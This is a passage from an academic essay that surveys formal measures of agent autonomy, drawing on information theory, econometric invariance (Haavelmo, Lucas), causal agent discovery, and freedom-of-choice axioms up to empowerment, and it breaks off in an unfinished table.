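Albantakis argues that when researchers know the whole mechanism, as they do for these agents, they have little reason to prefer scores based on observation to causal ones. Albantakis accepts that, as a result, two systems with the same behaviour may differ widely in autonomy.

The difference can persist even when the systems also go through equivalent internal states. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three networks with the same input-output behaviour and overall state transitions, but different causal structures. Effective information depends only on the transitions between whole states, so it would be identical for all three. Anyone who ranks their autonomy differently has to explain what the extra causal structure contributes to self-government.

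There is a similar dispute about consciousness. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) discusses the objection that if changing some mechanisms could make a system unconscious without changing its outward responses, those mechanisms aren't needed to explain the empirical data. The objection seems at least as strong against measures of autonomy, since governing itself is supposed to affect what an agent does.

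One reply is that an agent's construction matters when someone alters its internals. Suppose two agents respond identically to every sequence of inputs, but one stores the meaning of a symbol in a single unit, while the other stores three copies and uses the majority value. Flipping one of these units reverses the first agent's turns but leaves the second agent's unchanged. Construction therefore affects how easily someone else can take control of an agent, which is a better reason to examine its internals than integration for its own sake.

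Requiring a positive $\Phi$ would be much stricter. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) argues that integrated information theory rules out consciousness in Google's language model LaMDA, partly because each of its blocks is a feed-forward network. A similar rule for autonomy would exclude the feed-forward agent that solved the two-symbol task, even though it completed the same paths as the agents with loops.

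### How autonomy changes during training

Ingel and colleagues asked whether an agent's autonomy rises or falls as it learns. Their first task took place on a 5×5 grid where food could appear in any corner. The agent gained 10 points for reaching the food and lost 1 for each move. At every step, uneaten food vanished with a probability of 0.04 in one version and 0.1 in the other. The best policy is to go after the food every time in the 0.04 version and only when it is close in the 0.1 version. The researchers trained the agent by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it until it is optimal.

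This agent had no memory, so the researchers had to define an internal state for it. They chose the set of corners it was heading for, because preliminary results with its location as the state were hard to interpret. The score therefore describes a variable that the researchers worked out from the policy and that no part of the agent stored.

As the policy improved, the information shared between the agent's destination and the food's location rose, and so did NTIC. The paper's results section reports that the autonomy measures decreased in the grid task, but its discussion says that autonomy increased through most of the training in both tasks and decreased at the end. Both sections say that autonomy fell as the policy neared the optimum because optimal behaviour leaves the agent less freedom to vary, but they disagree about what happened before that. The evidence for the trend in the pattern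 task is a plot of a single training run.

In the 0.04 version, the fully trained agent always heads for the food. The food's location determines where the agent goes, so the information unique to the agent is 0. This is the closest case in either study to the foraging animal, and an extreme case of the problem with well-adapted agents.

The second task required the agent to reproduce the repeating pattern 2, 1, 1. Each round of three symbols was hidden with probability $h$, and the agent then had to rely on memory. It gained 1 point for a correct symbol and lost 0.9 for a wrong one. For each of 11 values of $h$ from 0 to 1, the researchers trained a neural network with a memory from 30 random starting points, producing 330 agents in total. Every 100 training steps, they froze the agent, recorded 600 time steps of behaviour and sorted the state of its memory into 15 bins.

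When nine rounds in ten were hidden, the correlation between shared information and success during training was 0.92. When only one round in ten was hidden, it was −0.07, since the agent could mostly copy what it saw. At the end of training, $A_0$ was a larger fraction of the total information when $h$ was higher, which Ingel and colleagues interpret as greater autonomy. But $A_0$ measured in bits was lower, and its fraction rose only because the total fell even faster. Whether hiding the pattern increased the agents' autonomy therefore depends on whether $A_0$ is divided by the total.

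The source of the bits is also a problem, as it was for the path-followers. The frozen network contains no randomness, so if its memory starts every episode in the same state, conditioning on the environment's whole past would reduce the score to 0. In that case, the bits that $A_0$ counts as the agent's come from earlier observations. The experimenter can raise the agent's fraction just by hiding more of the pattern, without giving the agent any more control over its actions.

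Ingel and colleagues also tested whether unique information predicts how well agents cope with noise. They swapped one in five of the visible symbols, expecting agents that relied on memory to be unaffected. The correlation between unique information in the original task and success under noise was negative for $h$ from 0.1 to 0.6 and rose to 0.36 at $h = 0.9$, which accounts for only about 13% of the variation. The test was also weakest at that setting, because nine rounds in ten were hidden and the noise affected only about 2% of the symbols.

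The researchers also replaced the pattern with 2, 2, 2, which revealed more about the agents but not about the scores. Most agents copied the new pattern while it was visible and otherwise went back to the old one, which they had learned in training.

An anonymous reviewer of the paper raised the known problems with estimating information from histograms. Ingel and colleagues replied that the estimates converge when the number of bins is fixed. They do converge as the amount of data grows, but the researchers had 600 observations for 1,350 possible combinations of next state, present state and environment (though many of these may never occur). The grid task avoids this problem because its probabilities are exact. The reviewer also suspected that some of the findings followed from the definitions. The researchers agreed that the decomposition follows from them, but replied that the way its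 parts change during training does not. They described the work as an initial demonstration.

### Larger systems

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to apply $A_m$, $A^*$ or informational closure to a large learned system. One obstacle is the number of possible states. An evolved agent with four sensors, four hidden units and three motors has 2,048, so a computer can list what happens after each, but a network of 300 on/off units has about $10^{90}$. The scores can instead be estimated from recordings, but this requires enough data to cover the states that actually occur. Learning makes estimation harder because the statistics change while researchers are collecting the data. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about how such changes affect significance tests. It includes active information storage, a close relative of $A^*$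 that measures how much information a process's past carries about its next state.

Researchers have applied related measures to larger systems, but for other purposes. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates how much these agents can influence their environment. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for synergy between pairs of components inside several language models. They found that most of it was in the middle layers, and that disabling the most synergistic components changed the models' behaviour more than disabling components at random. Working with pairs kept the calculation manageable, since the full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more variables, as Riedl and Rosas (2026) note in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*.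 This kind of synergy concerns how a model's parts work together, so a model could have a lot of it and still do exactly what someone else tells it to.

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, come closer to the boundary between agent and environment. They studied 21 trained agents controlling a simulated running robot. Their measure is

$$P=\frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

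where $S$ is the agent's observation, $A$ its action and $S'$ the next observation. $P$ cannot exceed 0.5, and it averaged 0.33 for these agents. As a way to detect faults it worked well: monitoring $P$ and related quantities caught 89.3% of the disturbances that the researchers introduced, compared with 44% for monitoring reward. They interpret the gap between 0.33 and 0.5 as the cost of making actions depend on observations. However, they also report the same kind of gap for a mechanical system with no agent in it, which makes it hard to treat as a sign of agency. It can't serve as a measure of autonomy either, because $P$ would be the same if an operator had chosen exactly the same actions for the robot.

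## Should an autonomous agent's policy stay the same when its environment changes?

Information measures describe an agent in the surroundings where someone recorded or tested it. Another approach is to change the surroundings and see what stays the same. Around 1940, decades before anyone measured autonomy in bits, economists defined an autonomous relation as one that held despite changes elsewhere. A recent definition of agency seems to require the reverse, because it counts a system as an agent only if its policy would change when its surroundings did.

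### Haavelmo's car

In 1938 the economist Ragnar Frisch wrote a memorandum for the League of Nations, which Hendry and Morgan (1995) published as *Autonomy of Economic Relations*. It discussed Jan Tinbergen's attempt to test theories of the business cycle by fitting equations to statistics. Frisch admired the work but complained that Tinbergen treated the fitted equations as the same kind of thing as the relations in economic theory. A fitted equation may hold only because certain circumstances happened to persist throughout the period the data cover. A speaker in *Semaine d'étude sur le role de l'analyse econometrique*, a record of a study week on econometrics, explains that Frisch's original concept of autonomy referred to a feature of the economy, such as a parameter, that stays the same when other things change.

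Trygve Haavelmo took the term "autonomy" from Frisch and illustrated it with a car. On a flat, dry road, a driver can measure exactly how the car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. The resulting curve is enough for driving at any chosen speed, but it may fail as soon as some working part of the car changes. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, concludes that the curve has very little autonomy because it depends on many other relations holding at the same time. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have a lot of autonomy because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens in the others.

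To make this exact, let $\Omega$ be the set of all the ways the whole system might work, and $\Omega_A$ the subset in which a relation $A$ holds. Haavelmo assigns each subset a size, which can reflect its importance or credibility. The degree of autonomy of $A$ is greater the larger $\Omega_A$ is compared with $\Omega$. The simplest formula with this property is

$$\text{autonomy}(A)=\frac{\mu(\Omega_A)}{\mu(\Omega)}$$

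where $\mu$ is the size. Suppose the road, the tyres and the engine can each be in one of two conditions, which makes eight equally weighted cases. The pedal curve holds in only one of them and scores 1/8. The relation between how fast the wheels turn and how fast the car moves depends only on the tyres' grip, so it scores 1/2. The laws of friction hold in all eight cases and score 1.

The score covers changes that could happen, but how constant a relation looks in the data depends, as Haavelmo points out, on which changes did happen. A curve fitted during a long dry spell can look perfectly stable and still score 1/8. The formula also favours vague claims. "Pressing the pedal harder never slows the car" holds in at least as many cases as the exact curve, because it rules out less.

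### Lucas on decision rules

Haavelmo's definition applies to relations of any kind, including the rules by which people decide. Robert Lucas argued that such rules usually have little autonomy. Economists who wanted to compare government measures used models of the form

$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta,\varepsilon_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ contains the government's actions and other outside influences, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock and $\theta$ is a list of numbers estimated from past data. To compare two tax plans, they put each plan into $x_t$ and kept $\theta$ the same. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that $\theta$ reflects the decision rules of firms and consumers, who choose those rules partly on the basis of what they expect the government to do. If $\lambda$ describes the government's own rule, then $\theta$ is really $\theta(\lambda)$,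 and it changes along with the plan under study.

One of Lucas's examples is an investment tax credit, which refunds firms part of the price of new equipment. Economists had estimated the effects of these credits on the assumption that firms expected each one to be permanent. But a firm that expects a credit to disappear has an extra reason to buy now. Lucas compared a credit that governments introduce often and withdraw quickly with one that they introduce rarely and keep for good. In the extreme case, the short-lived credit raises the amount of capital that firms want by

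$$\frac{2+r-\delta}{r+\delta}$$

times as much as the permanent one, where $r$ is the cost of capital and $\delta$ the rate at which equipment wears out. With $r=0.14$ and $\delta=0.15$, the ratio is about 7. For a credit that lasts one year on average and returns after an average of five, it is about 4.5. These are calculations from a simple model, and Lucas expected a more realistic delay in investment to reduce the second figure somewhat. Even so, a rule estimated under one pattern of credits could be badly wrong under another.

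People's decision rules therefore lack autonomy in Haavelmo's sense because people respond sensibly to their situation. This makes it doubtful that this kind of autonomy, applied directly to an agent's policy, has much to do with self-government.

### One policy for every environment

Still, the idea is easy to apply. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be a class of environments and $\pi_e$ the policy that an agent uses in environment $e$. The policy is *invariant* over $\mathcal{E}$ if

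$$\pi_e=\pi\quad\text{for all } e\in\mathcal{E}$$

Keeping the same policy in every environment seems a poor criterion of autonomy. By that standard, a stone, which does nothing in any environment, and a clock, which keeps ticking in most of them, would be more autonomous than an animal that learns where to find food in each new valley. The criterion has some appeal because an agent looks easy to control if anyone can change its policy by rearranging its surroundings, and some philosophers use a related kind of invariance to test for manipulation.

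It is also unclear what counts as a change of policy. Because a policy takes the agent's whole history of observations as input, it already includes any learning from them. For example, an animal that tries two pools and then keeps returning to the fuller one will acquire different habits in different valleys, but it follows the same rule in all of them. On this broad reading, any agent whose rule for learning stays the same has an invariant policy, however much its behaviour changes.

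An ordinary learning animal can fail the criterion only if we divide its life into episodes. $\pi_e$ is then the rule the animal follows within an episode once it is familiar with $e$. On this narrower reading, "go to the north pool" and "go to the south pool" are different policies.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably choose a different price if its customers became more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The definition concerns agency, but it offers a direct alternative to policy invariance as a criterion of autonomy.

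Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, which is the decision $D$. Because of some ice, its position $X$ matches its choice with probability $p=0.75$, and otherwise it slides the other way. There is cheese in the right square with probability $q=0.9$, and otherwise in the left one. The utility $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

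$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.675+0.025=0.70$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If $q$ falls to 0.1, these numbers swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. It will also go left if $q$ stays at 0.9 but the ice becomes so slippery that $p$ falls to 0.25. If both change at once, right is the better choice again.

An ordinary causal graph of this situation has the arrows $D\to X\to U$. A *mechanised causal graph* adds a variable for how each node works: the mouse's decision rule $\tilde D$, the slipperiness of the ice $\tilde X$ (which is $p$) and the placement of the cheese $\tilde U$ (which is $q$). To find the arrows between these extra variables, an experimenter changes one, holds another fixed and checks whether the third changes. The mouse's decision rule changes with both the slipperiness of the ice and the placement of the cheese, so the graph has the arrows $\tilde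 X\to\tilde D$ and $\tilde U\to\tilde D$.

Further experiments distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice, and its rule stops responding to $p$. This shows that position was only a means. The placement of the cheese passes this test because the mouse does not want the cheese for the sake of anything further along in the graph. The experimenter then checks that the mouse was adapting because of the effects of its choice. If its choice no longer affects its position, its rule should also stop responding to the placement of the cheese. An arrow that passes both tests leads from a goal to a decision.

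Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents, decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent makes the best possible choice after every change to a mechanism, which few real animals do. The mouse must also be able to find out about the change. An experimenter can arrange this by keeping the change in place over many trials and measuring what the mouse does once its behaviour has settled. If the cheese moves in a single trial without warning, the mouse's failure to adapt doesn't show that it isn't an agent.

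### The thermostat and its designer

If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. Because the thermostat's policy does not change, Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They reach the same conclusions about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the finished policy is fixed and generally does not.

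This seems the right verdict on autonomy, since the designers do all the adapting. It also suggests that an animal can be autonomous in some decisions and not in others. A foraging animal can learn a new route by itself when a river floods. A reflex may stay the same for the animal's whole life even if it becomes harmful, although evolution might have produced a different reflex in a different world. The criterion attributes the route to the animal, and the reflex only to the animal together with its evolutionary history.

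A fixed rule can sometimes adapt too. Suppose a manufacturer adds a sensor that detects whether the heater is heating or cooling, and the thermostat reverses its response accordingly. Its program never changes, but its response to a cold room does. The thermostat has one unchanging policy with two inputs if the new sensor's reading counts as an observation, but it switches between two policies with one input each if the reading is left out of the description.

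Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure's result also depends on which variables the model includes. If a model leaves out the real goal but includes the variables that directly affect it, the procedure labels those variables as goals. If a model of the mouse left out the cheese, the mouse would appear to want to reach the right square for its own sake.

### Action, policy and goal

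The mouse still wants cheese when its policy changes, which suggests a compromise between the two criteria. Perhaps an autonomous agent has a fixed goal and adapts its policy to achieve it. Haavelmo describes economic choice similarly. A person's preferences determine the "best decision" under given conditions, so the same preferences can lead to different decisions when conditions change.

A small example separates the three things that could stay fixed. An animal sees a light on its left or its right and goes to one side. The food is on the same side as the light in environment A and on the opposite side in environment B. The animal has had time to learn which environment it is in.

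| Agent | Moves in A (light left, light right) | Moves in B (light left, light right) | Same action always? | Same policy in A and B? | Same goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be on the left | left, left | left, left | yes | yes | yes |
| Wants to reach the light | left, right | left, right | no | yes | yes |
| Wants food | left, right | right, left | no | no | yes |
| Wants food in A, wants to avoid it in B | left, right | left, right | no | yes | no |

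Only the agent that consistently wants food has a fixed goal and a changing policy. It can still take the same action in both environments, since it goes left when the light is on the left in A and when the light is on the right in B. A single action is therefore weak evidence of whether the policy has changed.

The last three agents behave identically in environment A. Testing them in B identifies the agent that always wants food, but the other two still behave identically. One always wants light, and the other has reversed its attitude to food, which exactly cancels the change in the environment. No observation in A or B rules out the second description, although it sounds contrived.

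### Almost anything can have a goal

A result in *Formalising the intentional stance* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) makes the problem worse. The paper studies when it is consistent to describe a system as if it were pursuing a goal. The description is a *teleo-environment*, which receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings together with a success signal that the system cannot see. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher probability of success occurring at least once. The paper proves that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the unique optimum for some teleo-environment.

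Every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal in some teleo-environment. An example is one that produces every possible sensor reading with positive probability and, at each step, gives the system a 1/2 chance of success if it has so far done exactly what the policy prescribes, and no chance otherwise. A system that always follows the policy will eventually succeed with probability 1. A system with any chance of departing from it might do so before succeeding, and would then never succeed, so its probability of success is below 1. A random policy can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, so are the policies in it.

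By this standard, a stone is perfectly rational if its goal is to lie still. The thermostat with the altered heater can also keep its goal of warming the room. A teleo-environment describes the world as the system supposedly believes it to be, so an observer can say that the thermostat wants warmth and wrongly believes that the heater still heats. McGregor and colleagues accept that several descriptions are possible, because they regard talk of goals and beliefs as a perspective that an observer may choose to take. But if every deterministic system has a fixed goal under some description, requiring one for autonomy excludes none of these systems.

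Testing the agent in more environments helps only if the observer names the goal first. In the example with the light, each environment has two situations with two possible moves in each, so there are four deterministic policies per environment. Only one of them fits the goal of getting food. A system that picked its policies at random would fit this goal with probability 1/4 in one environment, 1/16 in two and about 1/1,000 in five. If the observer can invent the goal afterwards, all of these behaviours will fit some goal, such as "go left when the light is on the left in A, and right otherwise". A goal that fits any behaviour will survive every change, much as vague claims have an advantage under Haavelmo's definition.

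The observer also needs independent evidence of what the agent could have learned. Otherwise, the observer can excuse any failure to adapt by attributing a false belief to the agent. The procedure of Kenton and colleagues provides this evidence by requiring the experimenter to make changes that the agent can detect. The experimenter also checks whether the agent responds to those changes, instead of looking for a goal that fits its existing behavior. The stone fails this test, although it has a suitable goal under the theorem.

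Even a well-defined goal may change. Many economists answered Lucas by building models on "deep parameters" such as tastes and technology, which they expected to stay fixed when government measures changed. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) calls it mind-boggling that anyone thinks this makes the models immune to Lucas's objection. Haavelmo had already considered consumers who see things differently once a price change has altered what they buy. Each such shift gives them a new schedule of what they would buy at other prices. Adding past prices and purchases as variables may restore a single fixed relation, but Haavelmo thought only trial could show whether this works.

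Goals can be redescribed in the same way. A person who comes to care about music after years of listening to it can be described as having acquired a new goal, or as having always had the goal of pursuing whatever experience makes attractive. Requiring the narrower goal to stay fixed would count people as less autonomous for reconsidering what they want, which is strange for a criterion of self-government. Allowing the broader goal to count as the fixed one brings back the triviality problem.

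### What an adaptable agent must know

Adapting successfully to many environments requires much more than having a goal under some description. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that can do this must have learned what causes what in its environment. Their agent has a fixed utility function and receives information about each change, so its policy is $\pi(d\mid o,\sigma)$, where $d$ is the decision, $o$ the observation and $\sigma$ the change. This generalizes the thermostat with an extra sensor, because the complete rule stays fixed while the part that applies depends on the environment.

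The changes are interventions that set a variable to some function of its own value, for example by fixing it, reversing it or shifting it by a constant. The theorem also requires mixtures, in which an experimenter chooses between interventions at random with known probabilities. The agent's *regret* $\delta$ is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

A simple case shows how an agent's choices can reveal its knowledge. Food is on the left or the right, and the animal gets it by going to the correct side. Left to itself, the food is on the right with probability $a$. An experimenter moves it to the right by hand with probability $r$ and otherwise leaves it alone. The probability of finding it on the right is then $r+(1-r)a$. An animal that knows $r$ and chooses optimally will switch from left to right when this probability reaches 1/2. If the switch happens at $r=0.375$,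 then

$$a=\frac{0.5-0.375}{1-0.375}=0.2$$

The observer has learned how often food is naturally on the right by watching only what the animal does.

The full proof uses the same idea to recover causal relations between many variables. Suppose a lamp is lit exactly when a dispenser contains food. Either the dispenser turns on the lamp, or the lamp triggers the dispenser. Records of the lamp and the food are identical in both cases, but if an experimenter turns the lamp on by hand, food appears only in the second. An animal that responds correctly to this intervention in both cases must have information about which one causes the other.

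By the theorem, an optimal agent's policies determine the exact causal graph and probabilities for everything that affects the utility, apart from rare, finely tuned cases. Richens and Everitt extend this to imperfect agents, from whose policies an approximate model can be recovered. That model may miss weak causal links, and when the regret is small, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. Richens and Everitt also tried recovering models from agents' choices in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables.

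The theorem has limits that matter for animals and robots. It covers decisions that do not affect the environment, such as predictions and bets, but not actions that change the state of the world when utility depends on the new state. It also assumes that the best policy depends on the environment. If doing nothing were best everywhere, a stone would have zero regret without any knowledge. Finally, the theorem implies only that the agent's policy contains enough information to recover a causal model, which need not be a separate component inside the agent.

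This gives the compromise some substance, because an agent must know a good deal about its world to pursue a stated goal well through a wide range of changes. But the theorem takes the utility function as given, so the agent would need the same knowledge if someone else had chosen the goal.

### The robot that always obeys

A remotely operated robot that obeys its operator in every environment has an invariant policy but is not autonomous. Its rule for choosing tasks, "do whatever the operator orders", stays the same when the terrain, the weather or the operator's own aims change. The relation between order and task therefore has the highest possible degree of autonomy in Haavelmo's sense, but its reliability makes the robot easy to control.

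The adaptation criterion does not exclude the robot either. If the ground becomes slippery, the robot changes how it walks, and if a valve becomes stiff, it grips harder. Its goal of carrying out orders stays fixed, and it adapts its movements to achieve that goal. If it does so with little regret across enough changes, its policy may well contain detailed knowledge of the world.

A more revealing experiment changes the consequences of the task. Suppose the robot's task is to close a valve, and doing so now floods the room. The operator sees the water and stops ordering the robot to close the valve, so the robot stops. The robot seems to have adapted, but it may have stopped only because the orders did. An experimenter can test this by hiding the flood from the operator but not from the robot. If the robot still closes the valve whenever it is ordered to, its choice of task adapts only through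 the operator.

Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar relationship inside some learning systems, where a *critic* predicts how much reward each action would bring and an *actor* chooses the action that the critic rates highest. If the actions' effects on the world change, the critic's rule changes directly, but the actor's rule changes only through the critic. Kenton and colleagues still count the actor as an agent, with its own goal of following the critic's ratings. By the same reasoning, the obedient robot would be an agent whose goal is to follow orders.

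When a robot and its human operator share exactly the same utility, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect and explain that such cases violate one of their assumptions. They hope later work will distinguish agents that share a goal. Until then, the procedure cannot show whether a robot that fully shares its operator's goal governs itself.

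Invariance is more informative about control if it distinguishes changes in what the operator wants from changes in what the robot's actions do. At the level of tasks, the obedient robot responds to the operator's wishes but not to the consequences of its actions. A foraging wild animal does the opposite, and the stone responds to neither. But the distinction fails when the operator controls the consequences. If a trainer feeds an animal only when it performs a trick, the animal adapts to the consequences of its actions to achieve a goal it already had. If the trainer starts rewarding a different trick, the animal's policy will follow the trainer's wishes almost as closely as the robot's policy follows its operator's.

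## Is an agent freer the more it can bring about?

An animal fed only by a trainer must perform tricks to eat, whereas a wild animal can find food in many ways. Both may have the same goal and adapt equally well, yet the wild animal seems freer because it could do more. Economists have tried to formalize this kind of freedom by ranking sets of options. Researchers on artificial life have instead measured how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes.

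### Counting options

Let $X$ be a finite set of possible options. A *menu* is a non-empty subset of $X$ from which an agent can choose one option. Write $A\succsim B$ if menu $A$ offers at least as much freedom as menu $B$, $A\succ B$ if it offers more, and $A\sim B$ if they offer the same. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, propose three axioms for such a ranking:

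- All menus with a single option tie, since none of them offers a choice: $\{x\}\sim\{y\}$.
- A second option adds freedom: $\{x,y\}\succ\{x\}$ whenever $x$ and $y$ differ.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing it again, doesn't change their ranking. If $z$ is in neither $A$ nor $B$, then $A\succsim B$ exactly when $A\cup\{z\}\succsim B\cup\{z\}$. Economists call this axiom *independence*.

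Together with transitivity (if $A\succsim B$ and $B\succsim C$, then $A\succsim C$), these axioms allow only one ranking, which orders menus by their number of options. Take four pools $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ where an animal might drink. By the first axiom $\{a\}\sim\{c\}$, and adding $b$ to both gives $\{a,b\}\sim\{b,c\}$. Likewise $\{b\}\sim\{d\}$, and adding $c$ to both gives $\{b,c\}\sim\{c,d\}$. So $\{a,b\}\sim\{c,d\}$, and swapping one option at a time shows that larger menus of equal size also tie. When menus differ in size, the larger one ranks higher. Since $\{a,b\}\succ\{a\}$, adding $c$ to both gives $\{a,b,c\}\succ\{a,c\}$, and every further option adds freedom in the same way.

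Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakens the axioms one by one to find out which one excludes quality. If adding a second option is only required not to reduce freedom, the only new possibility is that all menus tie. If, in addition, independence applies only to adding options and not to removing them, the ranking may count options up to some number and ignore the rest. An animal with three pools might then be as free as one with thirty. Quality affects none of these rankings, and Foster concludes that the crucial axiom is the first, which makes all single options tie and so excludes any information about how they differ.

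### Which options should count?

Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle". Van Hees writes in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004) that they regarded their theorem almost as an impossibility result, a reason to give up one of the axioms. Amartya Sen objected in 1990 that the real fault was ignoring preferences. It is hard to believe that a menu of three poisoned pools offers as much freedom as a menu of three clean ones, though both menus are the same size.

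The simplest way to include preferences is to rank each menu by its best option, but then a hundred clean pools offer no more freedom than the best one alone. Foster describes a less drastic rule for agents that might turn out to have any of several preferences. Menu $A$ offers at least as much freedom as $B$ if, under every one of those preferences, the best option in $A$ is at least as good as the best in $B$. An animal that may later want either water or shade therefore has more freedom with both than with either alone. However, the rule leaves many menus unranked. If every preference is possible, $A$ ranks at least as high as $B$ only when it contains everything in $B$.

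Van Hees argues that preferences affect the value of freedom but not how much of it there is. Using preferences in a criterion of autonomy also calls for caution because, if options count only when the agent wants them, someone who can change what the agent wants can increase the agent's measured freedom without giving it any new options.

Similar options cause a different problem, which Pattanaik and Xu illustrate with transport. A menu with only a train ties with a menu with only a blue car. Independence requires the tie to remain when a red car is added to both, so a choice between a train and a car offers as much freedom as a choice between two cars. They blamed independence for this result, and in 2000 they published a different rule, which Ryan (2012) summarises in *Freedom of Opportunity*. It divides a menu into as few groups as possible, with all the options in each group similar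 to one another, and counts the groups. The train and the red car make two groups, and the two cars make one. Van Hees objects that this rule ignores how much options differ, so a blue train and a red bus offer as much freedom as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

Van Hees proves that contradictions follow from an obvious repair, which is to let a new option add more freedom the further it is from the options already on the menu. Suppose the options are holidays of one, two, three and four weeks, and the distance from a menu is the distance from its nearest option. The menus $\{1\}$ and $\{4\}$ offer equal freedom. Adding 3 gives $\{1,3\}\succ\{3,4\}$, because 3 is two weeks from 1 but only one week from 4. Adding 2, which is one week from the nearest option in both menus, preserves this ranking and gives $\{1,2,3\}\succ\{2,3,4\}$. But adding 2 first gives $\{2,4\}\succ\{1,2\}$, and then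 adding 3 gives $\{2,3,4\}\succ\{1,2,3\}$. The ranking therefore depends on the order in which we add the options. Measuring from the furthest option instead of the nearest produces a similar contradiction.

Under another proposal, an agent's freedom depends only on the distance between the two most different options on its menu. Van Hees points out that, by this measure, people who may express only the two most extreme political opinions are as free as people who may also express every opinion in between.

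Entropy can be used to measure freedom from data about an agent's choices instead of judgements about its options. Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, holds that freedom and uncertainty are inseparable, and measures uncertainty by an *entropy rate*, the number of bits of uncertainty that remain about each new choice once the earlier ones are known. *The Application of Entropy to the Measurement of Social and Economic Freedom* likewise starts from the observation that people often take unpredictability in human affairs for liberty. If an animal visits four pools equally often, its choice has an entropy of 2 bits. If it visits one pool 97 times in 100 and each of the others once, the entropy is 0.24 bits. Options that an agent would hardly ever choose therefore add little to its measured freedom.

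Similar options still raise the score. Someone who takes the train half the time and otherwise picks at random between a blue and a red car scores 1.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who has only one of the cars. Among the test systems, the clock, which scored 1 bit on $A^*$, has an entropy rate of 0, but a fair coin gets the highest score possible with two options.

### Knowledge as a source of options

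An agent can gain options without gaining any new actions. In *Knowledge is Freedom* (2018), Scott Garrabrant defines knowledge in terms of which policies an agent could follow. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of environments the agent might be in. A policy $\pi$ gives an action for each environment, and $P$ is the set of policies the agent could follow. A fact is a function $\varphi$ that assigns each environment a value, such as "food on the left" or "food on the right". The agent knows the fact if, for any choice of policies $\pi_f$ from $P$, one for each value $f$, the combined policy

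$$\pi(e)=\pi_{\varphi(e)}(e)$$

is also in $P$. In other words, the agent can do one thing if the fact turns out one way and another thing if it turns out the other way.

An animal that can go left or right has two policies if it doesn't know where the food is, always going left and always going right. If it knows, it can also go towards the food or away from it, which makes four. The number of policies grows quickly as the animal's knowledge gets more detailed. An animal with four hiding places that finds out which of three predators is nearby goes from 4 policies to $4^3=64$.

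An agent can have more policies than another and know less. Suppose a number from 1 to 4 describes the environment, and an agent with two actions has time to work out either whether the number is even or whether it is greater than 2, but not both. It has six policies: two ignore the number, two depend on whether it is even, and two depend on whether it is greater than 2. A second agent with the same actions can work out only whether the number is even, so it has only the first four. Yet by the definition only the second agent knows whether the number is even. The first agent's two extra policies prevent it from knowing this, because it can't carry out the combined policy "if the number is even, act according to whether it is greater than 2, and otherwise take the first action", which can require working out both facts.

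The definition also implies that an agent that can unconditionally take either of two actions can't know which one it will take. If it knew, it could follow the policy "do the second thing if I do the first, and the first if I don't", which contradicts itself. An agent with only one possible action, such as a stone, knows every fact under this definition, because combining its policies always gives the one it already has. A commenter on the post suggests also requiring that some available policy respond differently to different values of the fact, which excludes the stone.

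Garrabrant admits to being confused about what "could" means here. The word matters as much for counting options as for defining knowledge. A robot running a fixed program will follow exactly one policy. How many others it could have followed depends on whether we imagine changing its inputs, its program or its owner.

### Empowerment

An action is worth little as an option if it makes no difference. *Measuring Freedom in Games* builds this into an economic measure by taking freedom to be the mutual information between players' strategies and the outcomes of a game. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, had already proposed a similar quantity for any agent with sensors and the ability to act. *Empowerment* is the largest amount of information that the agent's next $n$ actions can carry to its observation after the last of them:

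$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;O_{t+n})$$

Here $A^n$ is the sequence of actions, $O_{t+n}$ is the observation, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences. The formula treats the world as a communication channel through which the agent sends messages to its own sensors.

If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can distinguish. For an agent with four actions and one time step, empowerment works out as follows.

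| Results of the four actions | Best way to mix the actions | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
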